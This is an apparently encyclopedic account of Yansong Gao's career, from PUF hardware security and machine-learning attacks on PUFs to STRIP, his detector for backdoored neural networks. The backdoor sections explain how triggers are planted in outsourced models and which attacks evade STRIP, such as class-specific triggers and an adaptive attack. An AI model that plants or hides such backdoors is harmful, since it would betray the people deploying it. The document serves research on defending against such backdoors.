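# Yansong Gao: career and research, from hardware security to machine learning backdoors

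## Gao's career, employers and collaborators

Yansong Gao, who also goes by Garrison Gao, is a computer security researcher and a lecturer at the University of Western Australia, roughly equivalent to an assistant professor in the United States. His best-known work is STRIP, a 2019 method for detecting inputs that trigger a hidden "backdoor" in a neural network. A year later he was first author of a long survey of backdoor attacks and defences. He started in hardware security, with a doctorate on physical unclonable functions, circuits that give a chip something like a fingerprint, and he has continued to publish about them.

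### The basic ideas

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit or device whose random manufacturing variations give it a fingerprint that nobody can copy. Wires and transistors on a chip differ by tiny amounts that the factory cannot control. A PUF uses these differences to turn an input, called the challenge, into an output, called the response, so two chips of identical design return different responses to the same challenge.

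The usual alternative is to store a cryptographic key in permanent memory. Gao, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2016), in *Emerging Physical Unclonable Functions With Nanotechnology*, point out that an attacker with physical access can extract such a key, and that tamper sensors need more space and power than a smart card can spare. A PUF produces its secret only when the device needs it, and can also prove the device's identity. Before the device ships, a verifier records many challenges and the PUF's responses to them. To check the device later, the verifier sends one of these challenges and accepts the device if its response is close enough to the recorded one. The verifier uses each pair only once, so an eavesdropper gains nothing by replaying it.

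A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a probability for each class. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability. The function's behaviour depends on its parameters. The nine networks tested in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) had between about 280,000 and 4.1 million parameters each. Training adjusts the parameters automatically to make the error on a set of labelled examples as small as possible, and the developer then measures accuracy on a separate set.

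A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, which may be a pattern, an object or a word. Several of Gao's papers call it a "trojan". The opening figure of *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) shows the standard example, a face recognition system that an attacker has trained to classify anyone wearing black-rimmed glasses as an administrator. The system recognises everybody correctly when they aren't wearing the glasses. Such backdoors are hard to find because the owner's accuracy test includes no one wearing the glasses, so the model passes.

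Inserting a backdoor is often easy. Training a large network can take days or weeks on hardware that most businesses do not own, so they outsource the job or download a finished model, and whoever trained the model could have tampered with it.

### Education and posts

Gao trained as an electronics engineer. According to the biography in his 2016 PUF review, he earned a bachelor's degree in electronic information science and technology from the Henan University of Science and Technology in Luoyang in 2008, and a master's in signal and information processing from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China in Chengdu in 2013. His first two papers, on a signal generator for terahertz radar and the stability of control systems that switch between modes, were unrelated to security. Both came out in 2013, according to *Publications*, the list on his website.

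That same year he moved to Australia. According to X-MOL, a Chinese site with profiles of academics, he was a doctoral student at the University of Adelaide from September 2013 to September 2017. CSIRO's *Our Alumni* page also dates his doctorate to 2017. He worked in the School of Electrical and Electronic Engineering with support from the China Scholarship Council, a state body that funds Chinese students abroad, and the Australian Research Council paid for part of the research. His X-MOL profile also lists him as an exchange scholar in information security in Darmstadt, Germany, from July to September 2016, but his later employers' biographies of him don't mention the visit.

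His next two posts overlapped. According to X-MOL, he was at Nanjing University of Science and Technology from January 2018. The STRIP paper, which first appeared in February 2019, lists him at both the university's School of Computer Science and Engineering and Data61, the data and digital research arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The follow-up to STRIP that November and the survey of July 2020 list the same two affiliations, each with a Nanjing email address.

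CSIRO has two undated entries for him, both under the name Garrison. One lists him as a postdoctoral fellow at Marsfield, in Sydney, and the other as a "Research Scientist (indefinite)", meaning a permanent post. The second entry mentions a paper at NDSS, a leading security conference. The only NDSS paper on Gao's own list is from 2023, so the entry probably dates from late 2022 at the earliest. Only his current university profile mentions the promotion to Senior Research Scientist.

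It is less clear when he moved to Western Australia, because the university gives no starting date. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues), a paper for the USENIX Security Symposium of August 2024, lists him only at Data61, which also suggests that the Nanjing post had ended by then. His profile in Perth already shows papers from early 2026. A start between 2024 and early 2026 fits both, though affiliations on conference papers can be some months out of date.

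Gao's research interests, as listed in his biographies, also shifted from hardware security toward AI security. In 2016 he listed hardware security circuits and memristive devices, which are electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. His entry as a postdoctoral researcher at CSIRO lists hardware security and system security. The later entry lists AI security and privacy first and hardware security last, as does his current profile.

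Gao also continued to work on hardware security. In 2023 he published a new machine learning attack on a family of PUFs, and in 2024 he was first author of *DeepTheft*, a paper on stealing a neural network's design from the power a computer draws while running it. He also co-wrote a 2022 paper on using pulsars as a source of random numbers that anyone can verify, with a group that included the astronomers J. R. Dawson and George Hobbs.

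Gao's work can be confused with that of namesakes, a problem X-MOL flags on his profile. The safest check is his ORCID (a permanent identifier for researchers), 0000-0001-6029-5064. A computer science bibliography page titled *Yansong Gao* lists that ORCID with Adelaide, Nanjing and Data61 and credits him with at least 108 papers between 2015 and 2024. That count is somewhat high because the page often lists a work's preprint and published version separately. Gao's own list, which runs to 2024, has 40 journal articles and 22 conference papers.

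### Collaborators

Most of Gao's doctoral work came out of one small group. Gao, Damith Ranasinghe, Said Al-Sarawi, Omid Kavehei and Derek Abbott wrote four papers together in 2015 and 2016, all on PUFs or on the memristive devices that might be used to build them. Al-Sarawi, a circuit designer, and Abbott, who took his first degree in physics before moving into engineering, were both in Gao's school at Adelaide. Kavehei had also done his doctorate there, but by the time of the 2016 review he was lecturing at the Royal Melbourne Institute of Technology. He is not listed as a co-author on Gao's papers after 2019.

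Ranasinghe was in computer science rather than electronics, and he was interested in security for devices with very little computing power. He worked with Gao and Yang Su on SecuCode and later Wisecr, two schemes for securely sending new software over the air to radio tags. The tags in Wisecr have no battery. He is also an author of the STRIP paper, and is one of the few people who have worked with Gao on both hardware security and machine learning backdoors.

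Abbott and Al-Sarawi, who wrote a 2020 review of PUFs with Gao in *Nature Electronics*, were also co-authors on his backdoor papers by 2023. So was Hua Ma, who had worked with the same group on a wireless sensor with a built-in PUF (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2017). In 2024 Ma was first author of a backdoor attack paper at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, with Gao as a corresponding author.

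Gao's constant collaborator at Data61 is Surya Nepal, who co-wrote the STRIP paper, its sequel, the survey and much else. Nepal's colleague Shiping Chen, who also co-wrote STRIP, recalls on the CSIRO page that he helped Nepal build the distributed systems security group "from scratch" after a merger in 2015.

Three others at Data61 each brought a different line of work:

- Alsharif Abuadbba worked with Gao on training models without pooling everyone's data. Their papers cover federated learning, where participants train a shared model and keep their data to themselves, and split learning, which divides one network between the user's device and a server. Later the two of them tested how well backdoor defences hold up.
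- Zhi Zhang's subject is Rowhammer, a fault in memory chips: reading the same row of memory over and over can flip bits in the rows next to it. He and Gao wrote about finding the fault, exploiting it and protecting against it. Zhang was also an author of the backdoor survey. He had moved to the University of Western Australia by 2024, while Gao was still at Data61, so Gao has ended up at the same university as one of his most frequent co-authors.
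- Minhui Xue appears on the list later than the other two, from 2023, in papers on backdoors, federated learning and attacks that use hardware to steal or disable a neural network.

Gao's main collaborator in Nanjing was Anmin Fu, from the same school. Some of their joint work is about trust in networks of small connected devices, such as how to check remotely that a device is still running the right software. They have also written about federated learning and backdoors. They kept working together after Gao left Nanjing, and Fu co-authored four of the five 2026 papers on Gao's university profile. Two of the four are about working out the format of network messages, one is about protecting the intellectual property in models and datasets, and one is about detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered slightly to fool a model.

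Hyoungshick Kim, of Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, became a collaborator through Data61, where he was a visiting researcher. Yeonjae Kim, from the same university, was a visiting student at Data61 when she worked on the sequel to STRIP, which extended the method from images to text and audio. With Gao and others, Hyoungshick Kim also measured how federated and split learning perform on small devices. Another project dealt with images whose content changes when a program resizes them, and a further one with showing that someone trained a network on a dataset without permission.

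Until about 2020, Gao was usually either the first author of these teams' papers or a contributor listed later. From 2021, he increasingly appears in his publication list as corresponding author, the person responsible for the paper, behind a more junior first author. His master's students Jianrong Yao and Huming Qiu were among these first authors. Yao wrote on PUF design, and Qiu on compact neural networks and then on backdoor defences. Gao still leads some papers himself, including *DeepTheft*.

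### Editorial posts and prizes

Gao is a Senior Member of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, and an associate editor of two of its journals. He joined *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* in January 2024 and *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in October 2024. Nine of the 40 journal articles on his list appeared in the second journal.

His university profile lists two "Best Paper" awards, one from USENIX Security 2024 and one from AsiaCCS 2023, the Association for Computing Machinery's Asian security conference. Both are more accurately called "Distinguished Paper" awards, the name USENIX uses on its page for the 2024 winner. That paper, by Li and colleagues, is about ruining a neural network's accuracy by flipping a single bit in the code it runs on. Gao is the sixth of its eight authors.

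*CASSOCK* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) won the AsiaCCS prize. It presents backdoor attacks designed to get past defences against class-specific triggers, which work only on inputs from classes the attacker has selected. Gao had a larger part in this paper, sharing first authorship with Shang Wang. He lists the prize as a Distinguished Paper Award in his own publication list, and Northeastern University reports the same honour for a different paper at the same conference in *ACM Distinguished Papers Award for paper on adversarial attacks*. At least two papers therefore won the award that year, so calling it "best paper" is misleading.

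He also lists an Outstanding PC Member Award from AsiaCCS 2024, which is for reviewing submissions as part of the programme committee (PC), the panel that decides which papers a conference accepts. Five members of a committee of more than 100 won the award, according to Michigan Tech's *Bo Chen Receives AsiaCCS Outstanding Programming Committee Award* (2024), which is about another recipient.

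## Doctoral research on physical unclonable functions

Gao's doctoral work on PUFs and the papers that grew out of it address two problems. The first is that a PUF's responses are noisy, so a verifier has to tell a genuine chip with a few wrong bits from a different chip. The second is that an attacker who has seen enough challenges and responses may learn to predict the rest, which amounts to copying the chip. Gao designed two authentication schemes to solve the second problem, but another researcher broke both. Gao later published attacks on PUFs, including an attack on a PUF his own group had designed.

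### Telling one chip from another

To judge whether a response is close enough to the recorded one, the verifier counts the bit positions at which the two differ, which is called the Hamming distance. If the recorded response is 10110010 and the chip now returns 10110011, the distance is 1, or 12.5% of the eight bits. A different chip might return 00111001 for the same challenge, which differs from the recorded response in four positions, or 50%.

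Reliability is how consistently one chip gives the same response to the same challenge, calculated as 100% minus the average distance between its responses. Uniqueness is the average distance between different chips' responses to the same challenge, ideally 50%. An average of 100% would be as bad as 0%, because anyone holding one chip could work out another's response by flipping every bit.

The verifier also needs a cut-off for how many wrong bits to accept. In *Modeling Attack Resilient Reconfigurable Latent Obfuscation Technique for PUF based Lightweight Authentication*, Gao, Al-Sarawi and colleagues (2017) treat the bits as independent and take 5% as the worst-case error rate of a common design. On a 128-bit response, the genuine chip would then get about six bits wrong and a different chip about 64. If the verifier accepts up to 30 wrong bits, the chance of rejecting the genuine chip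 and the chance of accepting a different one are each below one in a billion. With a higher cut-off, it would reject fewer genuine chips but accept more impostors. They look for the cut-off where the two error rates are equal, and aim for both to be below one in a million.

### PUFs made from memristors

In 2015, Gao published two PUF designs that use memristors. He presented mrPUF at ACNS, a conference on applied cryptography. The name predates his involvement, as a preprint titled *mrPUF* (2013) came out seven months before he started his doctorate.

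Gao, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2015) describe the other design, mrSPUF, in *Memristive crypto primitive for building highly secure physical unclonable functions*, published in *Scientific Reports*. The resistance of switched-on memristors varies widely from one to another, which is a problem in a memory but very useful in a PUF. In mrSPUF, the memristors sit where the wires of a tiny grid cross, and a control circuit switches them all on. The challenge then selects the ten memristors where one column crosses ten rows. Five of them set the speed of one ring oscillator, a loop of inverters whose output flips back and forth at a steady rate, and the other five set the speed of a second. The response is a single bit that records which oscillator is faster.

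A 100 by 100 memristor grid has 2.18 × 10¹⁷ possible challenges, because each challenge combines one of 100 columns with one of about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ ways to pick two groups of five rows. Reading every response at ten million a second would take more than 690 years. That stops an attacker from copying all the responses, but it is little evidence that a learning algorithm couldn't predict them from a sample. The 64-stage arbiter PUF described below has even more challenges, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and is easy to predict. Gao and colleagues report separate tests in which mrSPUF resisted such attacks.

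Its other figures look good. Across 100 simulated chips, 128-bit responses differed by 64.1 bits on average, a uniqueness of 50.07%. The average error rate was 1.5% when the supply voltage fell by 10%, 4.9% at 85 °C, and 7.5% in the worst combination tested, low voltage at −20 °C.

However, the group simulated a 40-by-40 grid rather than building a chip. They took the resistances from published measurements of a real grid and used the temperature behaviour of ordinary metal resistors. The uniqueness figure is especially weak evidence, because they found values close to 50% for mrSPUF and the two other memristor PUFs they compared it with, and attributed this to simulation.

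More distinctively, the owner can change the fingerprint. A memristor that is switched off and on again settles at a slightly different resistance, as measurements over 5,000 cycles of a single device show. Reprogramming the grid therefore turns it into a new PUF without extra circuitry, which would help if somebody had compromised the old one.

### Correcting noise and using it

A verifier can accept a response with 7.5% of its bits wrong, but an encryption key must be exactly right. The usual remedy is a fuzzy extractor, which creates helper data at enrolment and later uses it to correct the errors. Correction takes the most computation, often too much for a radio tag without a battery. A reverse fuzzy extractor moves that step to the server. The tag only computes helper data for its new, noisy response, and the server uses this data to reconcile the response with its stored copy.

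Gao worked with Yang Su, Lei Xu and Damith Ranasinghe to reduce the overhead further in their 2019 paper, "Lightweight (reverse) fuzzy extractor with multiple reference PUF responses". The manufacturer records several reference responses to the same challenge under different conditions, such as different temperatures. One of them was probably recorded under conditions close to the device's current ones, which leaves fewer errors to correct.

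A PUF sensor uses the noise in a chip's responses, which shift with temperature and supply voltage, to take measurements. A verifier who knows how a particular chip behaves under each condition can infer the reading from the response and confirm which chip took it. In *PUF sensor*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2017) built a protocol on this idea that withstands eavesdropping and detects anyone altering the reading on its way to the verifier. The sensor needs no separate encryption circuit. Unlike earlier PUF sensors, it also doesn't need a "strong" PUF, meaning one that has a vast number of challenges and resists modelling attacks. The group tested the protocol on a ring oscillator PUF and got much better readings when they used only the responses most sensitive to the surroundings, which designers of authentication schemes try to avoid.

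### Why an arbiter PUF is easy to predict

Gao's schemes against modelling attacks use the arbiter PUF, which is small, easy to make on an ordinary chip, and accepts an enormous number of challenges. In an arbiter PUF, two copies of a signal start at the same time along parallel paths and pass through a series of stages, often 64 or 128. Each stage receives one bit of the challenge. If the bit is 0, the copies carry straight on, and if it is 1, they swap paths. Tiny manufacturing differences in the stages determine which copy arrives first, and a circuit at the end, the arbiter, outputs a 1 or a 0 depending on the result.

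Gao, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *MLMSA*, give the standard model of this race. For a PUF with n stages, the difference in arrival times is

Δ = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + wₙΦₙ + wₙ₊₁

and the response is 1 if Δ is negative and 0 otherwise. The weights w describe the delays in this particular chip. The features Φ depend only on the challenge bits c:

Φᵢ = (1 − 2cᵢ) × (1 − 2cᵢ₊₁) × … × (1 − 2cₙ)

Each bracket is +1 for a challenge bit of 0 and −1 for a 1. So Φᵢ is +1 if the signals swap an even number of times from stage i onward, and −1 if the number is odd. The signs matter because each swap turns a lead on the top path into a lead on the bottom path.

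In a PUF with three stages, the challenge 101 gives Δ = w₁ − w₂ − w₃ + w₄, and the challenge 001 gives Δ = −w₁ − w₂ − w₃ + w₄. Only the sign of w₁ has changed. If the chip's two responses differ, an attacker learns that |w₁| is larger than |−w₂ − w₃ + w₄|, and if they agree, that it is smaller.

Each further pair narrows down the weights in the same way. A 128-stage PUF has 2¹²⁸ possible challenges but only 129 weights, and the attacker can compute all the features from the challenges. They then only have to find weights that give the right signs, which is an easy machine learning task. Logistic regression starts with guessed weights and adjusts them until the predicted signs match the observed ones. This takes several thousand pairs, according to IEEE's topic page *Physical Unclonable Function*.

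Designers tried to make the function harder to learn. In an XOR arbiter PUF, several arbiter PUFs receive the same challenge, and the chip reveals only whether an odd or even number of them returned 1. But each added PUF makes the output noisier, and the noise gives an attacker information. A response that flips when the attacker repeats a challenge must have a Δ close to zero. The attacker can use this to model the component PUFs one at a time, so the work grows only in proportion to their number.

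### Two schemes for hiding the responses

Gao's first scheme was obfuscated challenge and response, or OB-PUF, which he presented at a workshop of the PerCom conference in 2016. It makes use of the arbiter PUF's weakness, because the server carries out a modelling attack on its own chip:

1. Before the device ships, the server learns a model of each arbiter PUF in it. Someone then destroys the wires that gave direct access.
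2. To authenticate the device, the server sends a challenge with a few bits missing.
3. The device picks one of several secret patterns at random. The pattern determines which bits to insert and where. The device returns the response to the completed challenge without revealing which pattern it used.
4. The server uses its model to compute the response that each pattern would have produced, and accepts the device if one of them matches.

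An eavesdropper sees an incomplete challenge and cannot tell which full challenge produced the response, so there are no clean examples to learn from.

Giving the server several chances to find a match also gives an impostor several chances. Gao and colleagues calculate that with four patterns and four arbiter PUFs side by side, the server needs 599 exchanges to bring both error rates below one in a million. Sixteen arbiter PUFs cut this to 39 exchanges, or 15 if the server accepts one wrong bit per response, but they take up more of the chip.

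The 2017 paper also revises the scheme. The 2016 patterns were fixed, so an attacker who knew them had to work out the possible challenges only once. In the revision, extra arbiter PUFs on the device generate new bits to insert for every session, and the device also scrambles the response. The group then attacked simulated versions with an evolution strategy, an algorithm that makes random changes to a set of guessed weights, keeps the best result and repeats. On the smallest version, one run reached 77% accuracy in under five and a half hours, but breaking it would require about 90%. A 14-hour run on a larger version came closer, reaching 76% when about 81% was needed. After the group strengthened the circuit that generates the patterns, a 50-hour run reached only 62%.

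These results come from the designers' own tests, which used one family of attacks run on one desktop computer. The paper claims only "heuristic" security. Gao's publication list does not include the revision.

His second scheme, PUF-FSM (Gao and Ranasinghe, 2017), hides the responses completely. It places a finite state machine, a circuit that moves between states depending on its input, after the arbiter PUF. Here the state machine works rather like a combination lock. The server again has a model of the chip, and uses it to choose challenges for which Δ is far from zero, because noise doesn't flip those responses. Earlier work had found that almost 80% of random challenges qualify.

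The server sends a sequence of these challenges, and the responses drive the state machine. Only a correct sequence leads to the final state, which unlocks the output. Otherwise the device returns random values. The unlocked output is a hash (which nobody can feasibly reverse) of part of the responses together with a new random number the device generates each time. This random number prevents an attacker from repeating a challenge to find out which responses are unstable. Because the server avoids noisy responses, the device needs neither error correction nor helper data, which can leak information.

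In the paper's small example, random guessing would unlock the device about once in 620,000 attempts, and adding states makes a correct guess much less likely. The journal version, *PUF-FSM* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2018), adds an experiment to show that the design is practical.

### Delvaux's attacks

That journal version went online in August 2017. By early December, Jeroen Delvaux of KU Leuven in Belgium had broken the scheme. His preprint, *Attacks on Three PUF-Based Authentication Protocols* (Delvaux, 2017), covered PUF-FSM and two schemes from other groups. A revision, *Machine Learning Attacks on PolyPUF, OB-PUF, RPUF, and PUF-FSM*, added Gao's 2016 OB-PUF. The final version, *Machine-learning attacks on poly-PUFs, OB-PUFs, RPUFs, LHS-PUFs, and PUF-FSMs* (Delvaux, 2019), appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*, a leading security journal.

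All of these are impersonation attacks, which let the attacker pass for the genuine device. Delvaux finds that the schemes share a flaw, as their lightweight obfuscation logic gives too little protection against machine learning. This is a serious criticism of Gao's whole approach, because both of his schemes rely on a thin layer of logic to hide an easily learned arbiter PUF. Adding more logic would raise the cost, and low cost was the main reason to use a PUF.

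Gao does not seem to have published a reply, judging by the titles on his publication list. His group knew of the attacks, because *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices* (2019) cites Delvaux's preprint. The 2019 paper is about generating keys from memory cells, a different kind of PUF. Delvaux attacked the 2016 version of OB-PUF, so his result does not show whether the 2017 revision is any safer.

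### From designing PUFs to attacking them

By 2020 Gao had moved much of his effort to machine learning security, but that year he also reviewed the PUF field for *Nature Electronics*. Although the first silicon PUF dated from 2002, *Physical unclonable functions* (Gao, Al-Sarawi and Abbott, 2020) still describes the uses of PUFs as potential. These uses include detecting counterfeits, identifying and authenticating devices, and generating keys. PUFs could also support more elaborate protocols such as oblivious transfer, in which a sender passes on one of several messages without learning which one the recipient got. The review weighs these uses against the security problems that PUFs still face.

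Gao's later attack paper, MLMSA (preprint 2022, journal version 2023), shows how serious those problems are. The attack trains one neural network to simultaneously predict the response to a challenge, how reliably the chip repeats that response, and how much power the chip draws. In an XOR arbiter PUF, the power draw reveals how many of the component PUFs returned 1, while the response reveals only whether that number is odd or even.

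With all three sources, Gao and colleagues broke an XOR arbiter PUF made of 30 component PUFs with 128 stages each. Such attacks usually took less than an hour on a personal computer. The best earlier attack that used only responses had broken a 128-stage XOR PUF with seven components, and it needed 30 million training examples.

Measuring power requires physical access and some expertise. Reliability is much easier to observe, since the attacker only has to repeat challenges. The attack broke ten components using only responses and reliability, with at most 600,000 examples. It broke twelve, the number given in the abstract, in only one of five attempts. Reliability also helped on data from real chips. With 1.5 million examples, the network could model ten components when it learned from both responses and reliability, but only six from responses alone.

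MLMSA also broke the OAX-PUF, a design by Gao's group, including a version with 34 components when the attack used power measurements. *Design and Evaluate Recomposited OR-AND-XOR-PUF* (2021), with Jianrong Yao as first author, had described the design in a preprint nine months earlier. The OAX-PUF combines its component PUFs with a mix of logical operations, which makes it less noisy than an XOR PUF of the same size and defeats older reliability-based attacks. Its designers had already found it weaker than the XOR version against deep learning.

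## The move to machine learning security and the STRIP detector

### From chips to neural networks

Gao's first paper on machine learning security was STRIP, which he and five co-authors posted as a preprint in February 2019. Until then he had written almost entirely about PUFs and other hardware, according to his dblp bibliography page, *Yansong Gao 0001*. That month he also posted *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices*, the paper on making keys from memory cells. Shiping Chen, Surya Nepal and Damith Ranasinghe co-wrote both papers. Nepal had worked with Gao on a PUF authentication scheme in 2018, so Gao was already working with people at Data61 before he changed subject.

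The two papers show when Gao moved to machine learning security and with whom, but they don't explain why, and neither does the University of Western Australia's *Personal profile*. He already knew machine learning as a way to attack PUFs. Backdoors were also a new problem attracting money. Researchers had demonstrated them in image classifiers in 2017, and by 2019 the US Army Research Office and IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, were asking for ways to detect them.

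Gao presented STRIP that December at the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference in Puerto Rico, which accepted 60 of 266 submissions, according to his *Publications (full list)*.

### How STRIP works

STRIP, short for "strong intentional perturbation", checks each input while the model is in use. Gao and colleagues assume an attacker who has full access to the training data and the model and can choose a trigger of any pattern, size and position. The user has only the finished model and a small set of clean images, and has never seen the trigger. STRIP uses only the network's output probabilities, so it doesn't need access to the inside of the network.

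For each incoming image, STRIP does the following:

1. It makes N copies of the image and blends each copy with a different clean image, drawn at random from the user's set. The result looks like two photographs printed on top of each other.
2. It runs every blend through the network, which returns a probability yᵢ for each class i.
3. For each blend n, it computes the entropy, a measure of how evenly the network has spread its probabilities: Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ.
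4. It averages the N entropies.
5. It flags the image if the average is at or below a threshold.

If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is about 1.49 bits. If it gives one class 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. With ten classes, the entropy is highest when every class gets a probability of 0.1, which gives 3.32 bits.

An input-agnostic trigger makes the network assign any input to the attacker's chosen class. This makes most backdoors useful to an attacker, and STRIP exploits it to detect them. When an image with the trigger is blended with a second image, the network still returns the attacker's class with a probability close to 1, as long as the trigger remains visible. A clean image has no trigger, so blending it with a second image usually makes the network's prediction uncertain.

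Gao and colleagues illustrated this with handwritten digits. They built a backdoor into a digit classifier so that a small square in the bottom right corner made it classify any digit as a 7. When they blended a clean 8 separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the predictions varied widely. When they repeated this with the square on the 8, the classifier predicted 7 every time.

The formula measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities on each blend. It ignores whether the predicted class changes from one blend to the next, so it doesn't quite match this explanation. If the network gave 99% to "5" on one blend and 99% to "3" on another, both entropies would be near zero, and STRIP would flag a clean image. STRIP therefore works best when blending a clean image leaves the network undecided.

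### Setting the threshold

The false rejection rate (FRR) of such a detector is the share of clean inputs it flags, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of triggered inputs it lets through. A higher threshold lowers the FAR but raises the FRR.

The user has no triggered images, so the threshold has to come from clean ones. The user runs STRIP on the clean set, finds the mean and standard deviation of the entropies, and chooses an acceptable FRR. Gao and colleagues treat the clean entropies as normally distributed, in which case 1% of them lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. In one of their tests, the clean entropies had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so the threshold for a 1% FRR is 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30, or about 0.27. The paper gives 0.28, and rounding could account for the difference.

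At an FRR of 1%, a system that classifies 10,000 clean images a day would raise about 100 false alarms daily. Real attacks are presumably rare, so nearly all its alarms would be false. The user can't always fix this by lowering the threshold. For the square trigger on digits, an FRR of 0.05% would require a negative threshold, and STRIP would then flag nothing because entropy is never negative.

### Tests on images

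Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on three standard collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (ten kinds of animals and vehicles) and GTSRB (43 kinds of German traffic signs). The networks were small too, with between about 81,000 and 308,000 parameters, and the group mostly avoided complicated designs so that it could run more tests. For each trigger, it ran STRIP on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, with N = 100. These were the results at an FRR of 1%:

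| Images | Trigger | Mean clean entropy (bits) | Threshold | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST | Heart, as large as the image | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR10 | Small pattern | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR10 | Large pattern | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB | Small pattern | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

The abstract gives an "overall" FAR of less than 1% at this FRR, which is true of the average, 0.46%. The main text claims that the FAR is always below 1% when the FRR is 1%, but the paper's own table shows an exception for the square trigger. For that trigger, the user would have to accept an FRR of 3% to bring the FAR below 1%, to 0.75%.

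Clean inputs also had by far the lowest entropies on MNIST, so the network often still gave one digit a much higher probability than the others when two digits were blended. That may be why STRIP did worse on MNIST than on the harder datasets.

On CIFAR10 with the small pattern, the lowest entropy of any clean image was 0.029, while the highest of any triggered image was less than a hundred-millionth. A threshold between the two separates these images without error, so the paper reports 0% for both FRR and FAR. However, zero misses in 2,000 images is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.15%.

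The group then varied the attack on CIFAR10. They made the trigger up to 90% transparent, and so hardly visible, but STRIP still missed only 0.1% of triggered images at an FRR of 0.5%. They also tried a faint Hello Kitty picture covering the whole image, ten triggers that each led to a different class, and ten that all led to the same class. The highest FAR in any of these tests was 0.1%.

On a shallower network that classified only about 70% of clean CIFAR10 images correctly, STRIP had a FAR of 0.6% at an FRR of 1%. Most of the triggered images it missed were harmless, because the trigger had failed to change the network's prediction.

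STRIP runs on every input, so its speed matters. With N = 100, it classifies 100 extra images for each real one, but ten were enough on traffic signs. The check then took 6.125 milliseconds, compared with 4.63 for an ordinary classification. Gao and colleagues suggest running the blends in parallel if this is too slow. The user can choose N without any triggered images by increasing it until the spread of the entropies for clean images stops changing much.

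### Neural Cleanse and SentiNet

Gao and colleagues compare STRIP mainly with two other detectors that don't need examples of triggered inputs. Neural Cleanse inspects a model before deployment. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that would push every input into that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, that change is probably a trigger. SentiNet checks inputs at run time, as STRIP does. It finds the region of an image that most influences the prediction, cuts it out and pastes it onto other images. If the predictions for those images change, the region probably contains a trigger.

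Both methods have trouble with large triggers. Neural Cleanse looks for a small change, so it can miss a large trigger. When SentiNet pastes a large region onto another image, the region covers most of that image and makes the result hard to interpret. STRIP doesn't have to find the trigger, so the trigger's size matters much less.

The methods also differ in what the user must have. SentiNet needs the correct labels for its clean images, but STRIP doesn't need labels for the images it blends in. Neural Cleanse doesn't look inside the network either, but someone has to train clean and backdoored models to set its threshold. As Gao and colleagues point out, a user who could do that might not have outsourced the training.

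This is the STRIP team's own comparison, and its error rates come from different datasets. It also puts less emphasis on the main advantage of Neural Cleanse, which can warn the user before an attack and give a rough picture of the trigger, while STRIP can catch a backdoor only when somebody tries to use it.

### What escapes STRIP

STRIP is ineffective against class-specific triggers. Gao and colleagues built such a backdoor on CIFAR10, with a trigger meant to make the model classify images from only seven of the ten classes as "horse". It worked on 98.2% of images from those seven classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. A trigger like this depends partly on the image underneath, so blending in another image can presumably stop it from working, and the entropy then rises as it would for a clean image.

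The entropies of clean and triggered images still looked different when plotted, and the group thinks a user with some triggered examples could tell the two kinds of image apart. But STRIP assumes the user has none. According to the paper, Neural Cleanse and SentiNet have the same weakness.

Gao and colleagues give two reasons for setting these triggers aside. First, they are harder to insert in some settings, such as federated learning, where an attacker can't alter the classes that belong to other participants. Second, an attacker who only wants to target particular inputs might prefer adversarial examples, which don't require tampering with the model. The second argument is weak, because Gao and colleagues explain earlier in the same paper that a trigger is much easier to use in the physical world than an adversarial example, whose tiny changes a camera may not pick up. Glasses that act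 as a trigger only on certain people's faces would keep that advantage.

They also tested one adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows which defence is in use. It hid the difference between clean and triggered inputs, and the backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time. However, it gave clean inputs abnormally high entropy, always above 3.0 bits when the maximum is 3.32. A user who checked the clean entropies before setting a threshold would notice the problem. The group saw the same pattern on traffic signs, but they tested only this one type of adaptive attack, which they had designed themselves.

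### Extending the method to text and audio

An early version of STRIP had been tested on only two image datasets, and Help Net Security noted in *Detecting Trojan attacks against deep neural networks* that it was unclear whether the method would work on text or voice. In November 2019, Gao posted a follow-up paper that addressed this question with an extended method called STRIP-ViTA, for vision, text and audio.

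The sequel makes the method easier to use on images, because Gao and colleagues found that the images to blend in don't have to come from the same task. They checked CIFAR10 photographs by blending them with traffic signs, and vice versa, and still missed no triggered images.

They also tested STRIP on a backdoored traffic sign model that other researchers had published. This test was more independent, because the group had built the other backdoors itself, and STRIP did noticeably worse. It missed 7.3% of triggered images at an FRR of 3%, and 5.95% at an FRR of 5%. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a weaker backdoor, which worked on 97.44% of triggered images rather than 100%. In their abstract, they nevertheless say that the method can "always" achieve 0% for both error rates on images. In the abstract of the journal version, they add the condition that the attack must have a high success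 rate.

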